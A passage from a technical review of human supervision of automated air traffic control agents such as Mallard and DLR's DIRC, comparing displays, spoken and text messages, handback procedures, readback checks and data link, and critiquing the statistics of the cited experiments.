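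A supervisor can check a trigger such as "once the crossing aircraft has passed" against the radar picture. It is also more reliable than a scheduled time. If the crossing aircraft is slower than expected, a plan to descend BIGJET 347 at 14:23 may become unsafe, but a plan to descend it once the other aircraft has passed remains correct. An agent that announced its plans in this form would have to retract fewer statements.

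Mallard's designers propose two displays. For routine work, the controller would see the planned trajectories, the points where Mallard expects to issue clearances, the clearances ready for review, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. The reasoning behind them would appear only on request. For training and later review, a more detailed display would let controllers replay each conflict and see which solution Mallard chose. The designers believe this much detail would be an unnecessary mental burden during routine work.

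That proposal fits less well with the drone experiments, in which students made better choices when they could see the agent's reasons. Experienced controllers may need the reasons less often, but a supervisor who has to ask for a reason must first suspect that something is wrong. If she has just agreed by telephone that the aircraft at 160 will go lower, and the display shows only BIGJET 347's descent to 170, she has no particular cause to ask.

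Nobody has yet tested either display with controllers. Active British controllers and instructors have walked through Mallard's logic in example scenarios and said it broadly matched their own reasoning. They also prompted changes to how Mallard ranks its remedies. The designers have run early tests in a few simple scenarios but have not yet done the full evaluation.

### Sharing a sector with DIRC

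DLR's programme starts from a different staffing problem. Two controllers, an executive and a planner, usually share a sector, and DLR wants one person to be able to do both jobs with an agent's help. Böhm, Meier and colleagues report in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that in simulations, single controllers using assistance tools had handled up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity (the maximum traffic the air traffic provider has specified for it), but that the many new tools added to their workload. DLR responded with a digital controller that issues commands to aircraft itself.

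The agent takes the flights within its capabilities, and the person controls the rest while supervising the agent's work. In one arrangement that Böhm and colleagues discussed with test participants, the agent controlled all aircraft above flight level 365. The participants generally liked this clear boundary but thought it would complicate emergencies. An emergency descent, for example, could take an aircraft out of the agent's airspace within a minute or two.

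*Enabling Digital Air Traffic Controller Assistant through Human-Autonomy Teaming Design* (Jameel, Tyburzy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the system that supported several ways of dividing the work. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) describes the later interface, HI-DIRC, which is modelled on electronic flight strips, the digital successors to the paper slips on which controllers record instructions. HI-DIRC occupies an additional screen and lists the aircraft under DIRC's control and the commands DIRC has issued. In a separate area, DIRC can request approval for an action or transfer an aircraft to the controller. The controller can also take an aircraft back at any time.

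In *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025) had active German and Austrian controllers try a working prototype. The controllers found it more supportive and easier to use than they had found the designs at earlier workshops. This result is encouraging for usability but doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong command in the list.

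### A voice that DLR dropped

DLR describes HI-DIRC as a visual interface and does not mention a voice. Böhm and colleagues did consider one for the digital controller. At a workshop, they showed ten air traffic experts three designs: a simplified flight-strip display, a separate display with a copy of the radar picture, and an interface that communicated mainly by sound, with the separate display as a backup. They abandoned the audio version after the workshop because its sounds would disturb the controller's concentration.

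Participants in the next round of tests thought that a purely audio interface would not fit alongside a controller's existing tasks, but they found a signal tone useful for drawing their attention to a request. DLR never prototyped the audio design, so these expert judgements don't establish how well a speaking agent would perform. They also concern an agent that adds a new source of sound by talking to the controller, whereas an agent that spoke its clearances to pilots would use a channel that controllers already monitor.

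Böhm and colleagues then built prototypes of the two visual designs and tested them with four controllers and six other experts. Each participant looked at a still image of a traffic situation, heard a tone, and dealt with a request from the digital controller on the second display. When the participant looked back, something in the original image had changed, and the researchers recorded whether and how quickly the participant noticed it.

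| Request | Noticed the change after using the flight-strip display | Noticed the change after using the separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve a conflict | 100% | 88% |
| Handle an emergency | 44% | 63% |
| Change an aircraft's route | 56% | 38% |
| All requests | 67% | 63% |

Participants took about 19 seconds to deal with a request on either display. They missed roughly a third of the changes afterwards and took nearly 14 seconds on average to notice the rest. This suggests that answering an agent could take a supervisor's attention away from the rest of the sector, but the test had no comparison without a request, so people might have missed some of the changes anyway. The differences between the displays could easily be chance, because with at most ten participants, one person's result shifts each percentage for a single type of request by ten points or more.

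Participants preferred the separate display, rating it 6.6 out of 10 against 5.5 for the flight strips. They also looked back and forth between screens less often with it, 1.2 times on average compared with 2.9. Böhm and colleagues took this as a sign that people understood the separate display better. But that display contained its own copy of the radar picture, so people may have had less need to check the main one. In operation, that could make them slower to notice aircraft that the copy left out or displayed incorrectly. Participants wanted the agent's information on the main radar display, which would remove the need to switch screens.

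### Handing aircraft back

When DIRC reaches the limits of what it can do, it returns the aircraft to the controller. Diedrich's *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a student thesis DLR published in January 2026, describes two procedures. In a "redelegation", DIRC starts the transfer, usually because time is short, and gives the reason. In a "cancel delegation", the controller takes an aircraft back immediately, without waiting for DIRC to offer it.

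In an earlier DLR study, users wanted DIRC to return aircraft to the controller automatically in conflicts, in emergencies, and when it failed to find a solution. These are the difficult takeovers that Bainbridge warned about, since the controller receives a problem that the agent has already failed to solve.

Diedrich designed several versions of the procedure for three cases (a conflict, a partial system failure and a pilot's request for a new level) and had experts compare them. The resulting recommendations are practical:

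- **Return both aircraft in a conflict together.** If the controller receives only BIGJET 347, DIRC can still change the other aircraft's path while she is trying to solve the problem.
- **Use a countdown.** It shows the controller when the transfer will begin.
- **Give each aircraft one controller.** Diedrich found no advantage in letting the person and DIRC share control of the same aircraft. If DIRC lost its ability to manage heights, for example, it could in principle go on steering while the person handled climbs and descents, but each would then have to allow for the other's instructions.

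A countdown helps only if it leaves enough time to understand the situation. Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype is designed to provide that time. According to a description Diedrich quotes, its solutions keep traffic safe for a certain period after something unexpected, such as an aircraft losing its data link or failing to carry out a clearance within two minutes. The controller can use that period to catch up on the situation and become involved again.

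Mallard's 15-minute test without radio contact could serve the same purpose. If every current clearance remains safe for 15 minutes without further instructions, a supervisor has up to that long to work out what is happening. This protection would be weakest when Mallard had failed to find a safe plan and had to send the aircraft to free levels at once, leaving the controller to handle the rest.

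### How much traffic can they handle?

The strongest performance claim for DIRC comes from DLR's *Smarter Skies*, which reports safe and efficient handling of up to 125% of declared sector capacity in validation exercises with European controllers. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) likewise says that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the specified maximum. Bruder's 2024 slides list a validation study with controllers for autumn 2025. The figure may come from that study, but neither announcement gives its source.

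The announcements do not give the number of controllers, the length of the exercises or how people performed without DIRC. That comparison matters because declared capacity may include a safety margin, and a pair of experienced controllers might also exceed it for a while in a simulator. A fair test would give the same traffic to a human pair, a single controller with DIRC, and perhaps a single controller with the older tools. Judging by the earlier figure of 80% for single controllers, the improvement could be large, but the two figures may come from different sectors and kinds of traffic.

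Traffic volume is also weak evidence of how well the controllers supervised DIRC. If DIRC performed perfectly in the exercises, they could have ignored its aircraft without visible consequences. To measure supervision, researchers would have to increase traffic, make DIRC issue some wrong clearances along the way, and record how many the controllers caught and how quickly.

### Familiar advice and explained advice

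An agent can make its advice easier to accept by recommending what the controller would have done anyway, or by explaining why it recommends something else. MAHALO, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, set out to study these effects separately. The Bluebird sessions could not separate them because the agents differed in both their methods and their displays.

Suppose a controller usually resolves a crossing conflict by turning one aircraft behind the other. The agent could recommend that turn or a descent, and it could give a reason or leave it out. An experiment would need all four combinations. These acceptance rates are made up to show how the comparison works:

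| Advice | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the controller's usual method | 80% | 85% |
| Differs from it | 55% | 70% |

Here, matching the controller's method raises acceptance by 25 percentage points when the agent gives no reason and by 15 when it gives one, an average of 20. Giving a reason raises acceptance by 5 points when the advice matches the controller's method and by 15 when it doesn't, an average of 10. Reasons would therefore help most when the agent departs from the controller's method. An experiment that tested reasons only with matching advice would underestimate their value.

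An agent that copies a controller's style may also copy her mistakes, and she would be less likely to question them because they look like her own decisions. It would also give different advice to different controllers, which might confuse the colleague who takes over the sector. The TomJet case shows why explanations can be useful even when they lower acceptance, since Hawk marked TomJet as relevant and this gave the controllers the information they needed to reject its judgement.

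### What a readable agent gives up

Bainbridge accepted that methods an operator can follow might be somewhat less efficient, and Mallard's design shows where this might happen. Mallard stops at the first safe plan it finds, although a longer search might have found a shorter route. It can only use manoeuvres from its list of remedies. It resolves conflicts two aircraft at a time, so it may not be able to handle a dense cluster of traffic. People or other tools would have to take over outside systemised airspace, or when storms force aircraft off their routes.

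Optimising agents have fewer of these restrictions, but *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* notes that they often produce routes that meet every formal requirement and still look erratic to a controller. Such routes are also harder to express in standard radio phrases. Agents that learn by trial and error can issue a stream of tiny heading or speed changes that would overload pilots. A technique called online action-stacking combines these changes into single instructions, which makes the commands easier to read and speak but does not make the reasons behind them clearer.

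An agent that follows simple rules can have reasoning that is easy to follow but wrong. It may choose a standard manoeuvre that usually works, and so solve one conflict while creating a worse one several minutes later. Mallard tries to prevent this by simulating each remedy before using it. The choices stay familiar, and the computer does the detailed checking. The supervisor still has to trust the simulation, since she can't reproduce an hour of traffic in her head.

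It is still unclear how much planning quality is lost by making an agent readable. Aerospace America reports that Bluebird's researchers want to find out how their best agent compares with human controllers. Running Hawk, Falcon and Mallard on the same traffic would help to show how much is lost, provided the researchers also counted how many of each agent's mistakes a supervisor caught. If Falcon saved fuel but its supervisors missed more of its errors, a simpler agent could still be safer.

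## When the agent speaks

A controller has to look at Bluebird's magenta lines and DLR's command list to learn anything from them, but she also needs her eyes for the radar picture. A designer might therefore deliver some of the agent's messages by sound instead. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed the main theory in favour of doing this, and later helped run an experiment that shows the theory's limits.

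### Busy eyes, free ears

According to Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several limited supplies of attention rather than one general supply. Two tasks interfere most when both are demanding and draw on the same supplies. The theory separates seeing from hearing, spatial information from verbal information, and perceiving and remembering from responding. It also separates the central vision people need for reading from the peripheral vision that helps them stay oriented.

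Watching a radar picture takes sight and spatial processing. A message such as "BIGJET 347 to 170, level before the crossing" takes verbal processing whether the controller reads it or hears it, but reading it also takes sight, which she needs for the radar. The theory therefore predicts that she will follow the traffic better while listening to the agent than while reading its messages. If she is already listening to a pilot, the theory predicts the opposite, because the agent's speech competes with the pilot's for both hearing and verbal processing, while text competes with it only for verbal processing.

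Speech may therefore work better when the agent handles all the traffic in a sector, because the supervisor then has few other voices to follow. A controller who shares a sector with DIRC still talks to the crews of her own aircraft, so the theory supports the experts who told DLR that an audio interface would disturb her.

### Sound and the task it interrupts

An unexpected sound can also pull a person's attention away from a task, which is why designers use sound for alarms. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt (2005), in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*, discuss two possible reasons for this shift in attention. The start of the sound may capture attention by itself, or the listener may choose to keep listening to a spoken message because she has to hold it in memory, whereas a printed message can be reread later.

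Thirty-six undergraduates used a joystick to steady a drifting cursor. About every ten seconds they received a phone number of 4, 7 or 10 digits and had to say it aloud, as if dialling by voice. They heard the numbers in one trial and read them in the others, where the numbers appeared at positions ranging from directly over the cursor display to 45 degrees away.

The students responded to a spoken number after 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for a number printed beside the cursor display. The difference was greatest for four-digit numbers. But while the students were replying, their tracking error was 10% larger with spoken numbers than with printed ones. This difference did not grow with longer numbers, so the start of the sound probably caused it, rather than the effort of remembering the digits.

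Speech was better for both tasks once the printed numbers were about 15 degrees or more from the cursor display. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 15 degrees is a gap of about 16 centimetres. Performance fell even faster when the students had to turn their heads. Over the whole range of positions, tracking error rose by 70% and response time by 30%.

The case for speech therefore depends partly on where the text would appear. A voice might disturb a controller more than a label beside BIGJET 347's radar symbol, but less than a list on a second screen, where DLR put HI-DIRC. The 10% figure doesn't apply directly to a supervisor, who isn't steering a cursor, but a sudden message could still interrupt her while she was checking another pair of aircraft.

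### Messages that arrive and messages she must look up

Researchers who study teams distinguish pushing information (sending it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it or looking it up). A spoken message is always a push, but text can work either way because a designer can add a tone to announce it.

| Form of message | Attracts attention | Stays available | Leaves the eyes on the radar |
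|---|---|---|---|
| Silent text | Weakly | Yes | No |
| Tone alone | Yes | No | Yes, but gives no details |
| Tone with text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speech alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speech with text | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she needs to reread |

The last row looks best, although the designer has to fit two things into the controller's work instead of one. A fair experiment would compare speech with text accompanied by a tone, because the tone might provide the same benefit over silent text as speech does.

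All these forms of pushing are limited because the agent can announce only what it has recognised. If it overlooks a conflict, it issues no clearance and makes no sound, so a supervisor who relies on listening hears the same silence as when there is nothing to do. A written plan may at least let her see that the agent has made no provision for two converging aircraft.

### A synthetic pilot that typed

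The best-known software teammate in this field communicated by text chat. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes it. Teams of three flew a simulated drone over a series of targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft, and a photographer took a picture of each target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory used ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thought, to build software that acted as the pilot.

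The software handled text better than speech, so the laboratory moved its teams from an intercom to chat. It first tested this change with 20 all-human teams, half using voice and half using chat. Chat messages waited an average of 10.5 seconds before the recipient opened them. The voice teams scored higher in every mission, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Among the chat teams, those with shorter delays tended to perform better. The pattern of coordination was somewhat more stable in the chat teams.

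*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) gives an early account of this comparison and of a second experiment. In the second, the experimenters told half the teams that their pilot was software, although the pilot was always a person. The final analysis did not support Cooke and Myers's preliminary impression that teammates ignored the supposed software and wrote to it tersely. Those teams sent about as many messages as the others, and their navigators and photographers rated the pilot more highly. Ninety per cent of them later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the researchers thought the question might have prompted that answer.

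The experiment was also meant to measure awareness by cutting communication between team members and seeing how the team reacted. People largely failed to notice the cuts, because delays between messages are normal in chat. If an agent reported by chat and its connection failed, a supervisor might not realise it for some time.

In the main test, each of 30 teams worked with one of three pilots: the software, an inexperienced person, or an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. All the teams communicated by chat, and participants received a template for writing to the software because it had trouble with their ordinary wording.

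| Pilot | Team score (maximum 1,000) | Efficiency in photographing targets | Average number of status updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 293 | 820 | 14.9 |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Experimenter | 398 | 939 | 25.5 |

The gap in team score between the software and the inexperienced people could be due to chance. The researchers also had to estimate the scores for four missions in which the software stopped interacting with its teammates. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) summarise the result in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* as equal performance over whole missions but slower work at each target. Teams with the software relied more on asking for information and less on volunteering it. Unlike the other teams, they did not ask less as they gained experience.

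The best teams in this experiment communicated entirely by text, so their advantage can't have come from a voice. The timely exchange of information probably accounts for much of it. But the experimenter also flew the drone better than the other pilots, so it's unclear how much the messages contributed on their own. The experiment also involved teammates with separate jobs, not a supervisor who checks an agent's decisions.

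### An agent that talked

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, tested an agent with a synthetic voice on a task that loosely resembles air traffic control. Coloured squares drifted from the edge of a circular display towards its centre. The person and the agent had to clear the squares before they collided or reached a boundary around the centre. Small squares took two seconds to clear and large ones six. Clearing a small square earned more points, but letting a large one through carried a larger penalty, so people had to choose between scoring quickly and avoiding the worst penalties.

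The 24 participants were university staff and students without air traffic experience. Six worked at each of Bogg's four levels of automation: manual control, playbook, decision support and supervision. Each person completed three ten-minute trials in varying order, one with no messages, one with text and one with voice. The agent sent roughly one short message a minute.

The agent's messages depended on the level. In manual control, the agent only warned of problems. In playbook mode, it also acknowledged tasks and suggested how to deal with its warnings. In decision support, it added advice on which squares to clear first. In supervision, where it did the whole job, it reported what it was doing and why.

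| Measure, averaged over all levels | No messages | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares cleared per minute | 13.25 | In between | 13.74 |
| Score for feeling like a team | 14.6 | 14.2 | 19.0 |

Voice raised the number of squares cleared by nearly 4%, or about five more in a ten-minute trial. The difference between voice and no messages was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one as large, but the difference between voice and text was not. People also worked at a slightly higher rate with voice, but did not earn significantly more points.

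The voice clearly beat both alternatives on the teaming score, which came from a questionnaire written for the experiment. The same sentences shown as text had no such effect, so something about hearing a voice made people feel that they were working with a teammate. Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the voice, and one explained that "it allowed you to hear its thought process".

Workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ between the conditions. The SAGAT test of situation awareness largely failed. People left 70% of the questions unanswered and got 28% of the rest right, for an average score of about 8%. Bogg and colleagues disregarded the result but argued that better performance was indirect evidence of better awareness. This doesn't follow, because a warning can prompt someone to click on the right square without improving their understanding of the rest of the display.

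Results also varied between the levels of automation:

| Level | Significant effects of messages |
|---|---|
| Manual control | With voice, people worked faster than without messages |
| Playbook | With text, people cleared 14.5 squares a minute instead of 13.4, and earned more points |
| Decision support | With voice, people chose squares with higher rewards, but did not perform significantly better |
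| Supervision | None |

Text produced the larger gain in playbook mode, where people chose the squares and the agent cleared them. A single average for voice does not show this difference.

When giving decision support, the agent sometimes advised people to go for small, valuable squares instead of those nearest the boundary or each other. People followed 53% of these riskier suggestions when they read them and 75% when they heard them. Bogg and colleagues saw this as a possible danger, since a voice might lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. But the agent made these suggestions only when every square was well clear of the boundary, so following them may have been sensible. Bogg later tested whether spoken reasons make people more careful about unreliable advice.

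### How far the numbers hold

Bogg and colleagues presented the experiment as a pilot study and acknowledged that six people per level was a small sample. At the decision-support level, one person who obeyed every spoken suggestion could have changed the 75% figure considerably. The researchers reported no significance test for the gap between 53% and 75%.

The performance results have a less visible problem. The researchers divided each trial into ten one-minute samples and analysed them as if they came from different people, so 24 participants became 240 cases. But ten minutes of one person's work contain less independent information than one minute from each of ten people. If someone did better with the voice, perhaps because she was more alert in that trial, all ten samples would probably reflect it.

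An approximate correction shows how much this matters. The analysis produced an *F* value, which compares the differences between conditions with the random variation, of 4.14. With so many cases, a value above about 3.0 counts as significant. Allowing for the resemblance between samples from one person gives:

*F*꜀ₒᵣᵣₑ꜀ₜₑ𝒹 ≈ *F* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of samples per person in each trial (10), and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's minute-by-minute differences from one condition to another. It is 0 if those differences are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With a modest *ρ* of 0.2, the corrected value is 4.14 / 2.8, or about 1.5, which is far from significant. Any correlation above about 0.04 would make the result non-significant. The real correlation is unknown, but a value that close to zero would be surprising.

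Bogg and colleagues took the method from Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment on levels of automation. The problem does not affect the teaming and workload scores, because each person gave one score per condition. The teaming result is therefore the most secure finding in Bogg and colleagues' experiment, although it concerns how people felt about the agent and not how well they worked with it.

The text condition was also at a disadvantage, because each message stayed on the screen only as long as the voice would have taken to speak it. This gave people equal time with both forms, but it removed the main advantage of text, that people can return to it. Someone looking elsewhere could miss a message altogether. A list of messages that stayed on the screen, or text accompanied by a tone, would be a stronger alternative to speech.

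### No gain for supervisors

The claim that a speaking agent is easier to supervise depends most on the six participants at the supervision level. For them, neither text nor voice significantly changed any measure of performance or behaviour, and the averages were slightly worse with messages than without. They mostly let the agent carry on, whether or not it spoke.

This result doesn't show that speech is useless to a supervisor. The agent followed fixed rules, so its performance would stay the same unless someone stepped in. If its choices were acceptable, even an excellent supervisor might have had no reason to interfere. The experimenters did not make the agent fail, so they could not measure how many faults people caught or how quickly. Six people would also be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

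This leaves the central claim unsupported where support matters most. The performance gains came from people who were still choosing or clearing the squares themselves, and the messages may have helped them by pointing out what to do next. A supervisor must instead judge whether the agent is right. Bogg and colleagues concluded that a voice would benefit operators at almost any level of automation, but their results at this level do not support so broad a conclusion.

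The voice raised teaming scores most at the supervision level, where the agent spoke most and people's behaviour changed least. People felt more like members of a team without taking a greater part in the work. An agent that speaks often might therefore make a supervisor feel involved while she checks very little.

A direct test would have the agent announce some wrong actions and skip some necessary ones without saying so. Supervisors could receive the same information by voice, by text that stays visible and is accompanied by a tone, or by both. If speech helped supervisors catch only the announced errors, designers would need another way to reveal omissions.

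### Later comparisons of voice and text

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares written and spoken explanations from an artificial agent that people played a fast-paced game with. The 24 people in this comparison scored an average of 112.9 points with text and 116.0 with audio. The paper describes performance as equivalent, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 17 points worse with audio to 23 points better, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

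Participants' comments showed that several people in the text group did not notice the explanations until later sessions, while everyone in the audio group noticed them. One person realised only in the last session that the agent was communicating, and also scored highest in that session, though practice could explain the improvement. Speech reliably got the attention of people whose eyes were busy, but it did not measurably improve their play.

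*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) reports a trade-off in simulation, where text conveys information more efficiently and voice keeps trust closer to what the system deserves. These results depend on the model's assumptions about listeners and readers, which experimenters would still have to test with human participants.

### Saying what, and saying why

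The form of a message can't make up for poor content. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues used a driving simulator at Stanford University to test what a car should say about one second before it brakes by itself. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course with hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. They controlled the car themselves, and it braked automatically only to prevent a collision.

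Each student drove with one of four versions:

- **What the car was doing:** "Car is braking."
- **Why:** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."
- **No message.**

Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best of the four groups, averaging 1.06 times. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues suggested that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to think the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which was still their job.

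Of the six driving measures, only road-edge excursions differed significantly; collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time did not. If the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would still pass the usual 5% threshold about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The road-edge result was stronger than that threshold requires, but it needs repeating before anyone treats it as a rule.

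The students accepted the car more readily when it gave a reason. According to Koo and colleagues, the combined message made them most anxious, even though they drove most safely when they heard it. The claim about anxiety is hard to check against the published scores. The paper defines higher scores as more positive feelings, yet it gives the combined message a higher score than the message it says made people feel best. It also overstates the strength of the statistical result.

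The experiment used only spoken messages, so it offers no evidence that speech is better than text. It does suggest that announcing an action aloud without giving the reason can be worse than saying nothing. A standard radio clearance also includes no reason, but the comparison is imperfect. A driver can feel the car brake, whereas the clearance may be how a supervisor first learns that the agent has acted.

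A designer can also split the message between a visual display and speech. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a version of a racing simulator that projects the best line onto the track in green and explains it aloud: "Moving to the left will widen the arc of the next turn, preserving momentum." The designers judged that such reasons were too complex for simple graphics. For BIGJET 347, the radar display could show the planned descent and mark the crossing aircraft while the agent said "170, above the crossing traffic". The supervisor would hear the reason while looking at both aircraft.

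University of Michigan researchers found that a car's explanations built trust only if they came before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. An air traffic agent that applied this finding would give the supervisor its reason before issuing a clearance. In an urgent conflict, though, the extra seconds might be better spent getting the clearance to the pilot.

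## Commands spoken on a shared channel

The speaking systems in these experiments reported their actions. Koo's car announced that it was braking, but the announcement did not cause the braking. Such a report can be wrong, late or missing while the action still goes ahead. For example, an air traffic agent could send a crew flight level 160 by data link and tell its supervisor that it sent 170.

An agent that gives clearances by radio makes no separate report to its supervisor, who hears the same words the crew acts on. If the agent transmits 160 by mistake, she hears 160. This holds only while speech is the agent's sole way of commanding aircraft. If it could also amend a clearance by data link, she would need a display or a report to learn of the change.

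### The readback loop

A spoken clearance starts a short exchange:

1. The agent tells BIGJET 347 to descend to flight level 170.
2. The crew repeats the level and adds its callsign.
3. The agent compares the readback with what it sent, a check that researchers call the hearback.
4. If the two differ, the agent repeats the correct level and listens for a new readback.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) gives examples of pilots' readback errors from recordings of human controllers. One controller assigned a heading of 180 degrees, the pilot read back 120, and the controller repeated 180. Another pilot, told to fly at 200 knots, read back 300 and also got the altimeter setting wrong. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed.

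Cardosi's study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covered eight control centres. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) made a similar count, using recordings made in June 2016, for *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center*.

| | Cardosi | Lennertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of recordings | 47 | 10 |
| Clearances and instructions | 3,576 | 1,169 |
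| Wrong readbacks | 27 (0.76%) | 9 (0.77%) |
| Wrong readbacks the controller missed | 3 (11%) | 2 (22%) |

In total, controllers missed 5 of 36 wrong readbacks, or about one miss for every 11 hours of recordings. With so few cases, the true share of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. It may also vary with the type of control. Cardosi cites a study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold of controllers who handle traffic around airports, in which pilots made errors at a similarly low rate but controllers corrected only half of them.

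Long clearances cause a disproportionate share of errors. In Cardosi's recordings, pilots made errors on 0.4% of clearances with one piece of information, 1.4% of those with four, and roughly 4 or 5% of those with five or more. Cardosi recommended including no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected transmission, and an agent could follow that rule more consistently than a busy person.

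These error rates do not show every gap in the loop. Pilots gave a full readback of only 71% of the clearances, so controllers could not check the parts that crews left out. In 29 cases the pilot answered with a different callsign from the one the controller had used, and nobody corrected 18 of these. None of the mix-ups caused a serious problem, but a supervisor who relied on listening could match a clearance to the wrong aircraft.

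Readback catches mishearing but not bad decisions. If the agent clears BIGJET 347 to 160, into the crossing traffic, and the crew reads back 160, the readback matches the clearance and the exchange ends. The supervisor does get a second chance to hear the wrong number, from the crew.

The supervisor could also act as a second check on the readbacks. If she and the agent each missed one wrong readback in seven, independently of each other, both would miss only one in 49. They would probably miss more than that in practice, because a noisy transmission could mislead both of them, and she may listen less carefully if she knows the agent is checking too.

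### What pilots learn by overhearing

Everyone tuned to a radio frequency hears the messages on it, including those meant for someone else. Pilots call this the party line. *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements* (Midkiff and Hansman, 1992) describes how pilots use it to learn of turbulence ahead, gauge how busy the controller is, and confirm that their own radio still works. A speaker's tone can also reveal that a situation is urgent.

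Midkiff and Hansman found that about 90% of transmissions involving arriving aircraft in the Chicago area contained information potentially useful to other crews. They counted any such information, however minor, and noted that only a small fraction of it normally matters to a particular crew.

Pilots value the party line most near airports, according to a survey in Pritchett and Hansman's *Preliminary Analysis of Pilot Ratings of "Party Line" Information Importance*. *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995) reports that pilots gave party line information the highest of five importance ratings more than 40% of the time for the approach to an airport and less than 30% of the time for cruising flight.

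The same paper describes a test of whether crews use what they overhear. Seven airline crews flew a simulator while the experimenters played scripted radio exchanges involving other aircraft. The table gives the number of crews that responded in each way; three events have results for only six crews.

| What the crew could overhear | Did not notice | Noticed but did not act | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
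| Aircraft ahead reports sudden wind changes on approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Aircraft waiting below receive longer delays | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Aircraft ahead reports turbulence | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Another aircraft does not acknowledge an order to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Aircraft ahead is slow to leave the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Crossing aircraft cannot see the crew's aircraft during its climb | 1 | 6 | 0 |
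| Controller turns another aircraft towards the runway but not the crew's | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Light aircraft is heading for the crew's holding area | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Another aircraft crosses the runway as the crew prepares to take off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Crews noticed 45 of the 60 cases but acted on only 19. They missed most of the warnings in the last two events, when they were busy. When they did notice a traffic problem, they usually just became more watchful. Hansman and colleagues suggest that pilots were reluctant to imply, from an overheard message alone, that a controller had made a mistake, especially since they might have misunderstood the message.

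These studies all concern people overhearing other people, so applying them to a supervisor overhearing an agent is an inference. Some differences favour the supervisor. She can check a clearance against a radar picture, and she may be less reluctant to step in because her job includes overruling the agent. But she has to judge every command, whereas a pilot can ignore most of the radio traffic and listen for whatever affects one flight, and a synthetic voice may not convey urgency. The pattern of missed warnings is also a concern, because the traffic will often be hardest to follow just when the agent is most likely to need correction.

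Overheard speech also takes effort to filter. Hodgetts describes a theory that interference depends on how people process information rather than on its content. For instance, background speech may disrupt a task that involves keeping track of an order, because the listener's mind also processes the speech as a sequence. A supervisor deciding which of six aircraft should descend next might therefore have trouble ignoring an agent's series of clearances to other flights.

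### What data link takes away

NASA tested the loss of overheard speech with twelve airline crews flying simulated approaches and taxiing at Chicago O'Hare. Shelton, Prinzel and colleagues, in *Surface Map Traffic Intent Displays and Net-Centric Data-Link Communications for NextGen*, compared four arrangements:

- data link alone
- data link with a full spoken version of each clearance and reply
- data link from the controller with a spoken readback from the crew
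- data link with a map display of other aircraft's assigned routes

The experimenters introduced several errors without warning the crews. In one, crews about to land received a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar callsign. All six crews without routine speech accepted it, including the three with the map display, but none of the six crews with speech did. If speech made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 460 experiments.

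In another case, an aircraft had stopped on the landing runway. One of the three crews using data link alone landed without knowing it was there. Crews with the map display avoided it but were slow to recognise the danger. Crews with speech began discussing the aircraft as soon as they heard its clearance.

These results apply only partly to an agent. In the misaddressed clearance, the text was wrong but the spoken version named the right aircraft, so the crews had two conflicting versions to compare. If an agent chose the wrong level and then produced both the text and the speech from that decision, the two would agree and the supervisor would get no such warning.

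### What data link does better

Data link prevents some of the errors that readbacks are meant to catch. As Lennertz and colleagues explain, accents and fast speech can't garble a text message, and a crew can reread it instead of relying on memory. The system delivers the message only to the selected aircraft, so another crew can't accept it by mistake. Controllers can still select the wrong aircraft or send the wrong level, and pilots can misread what they receive.

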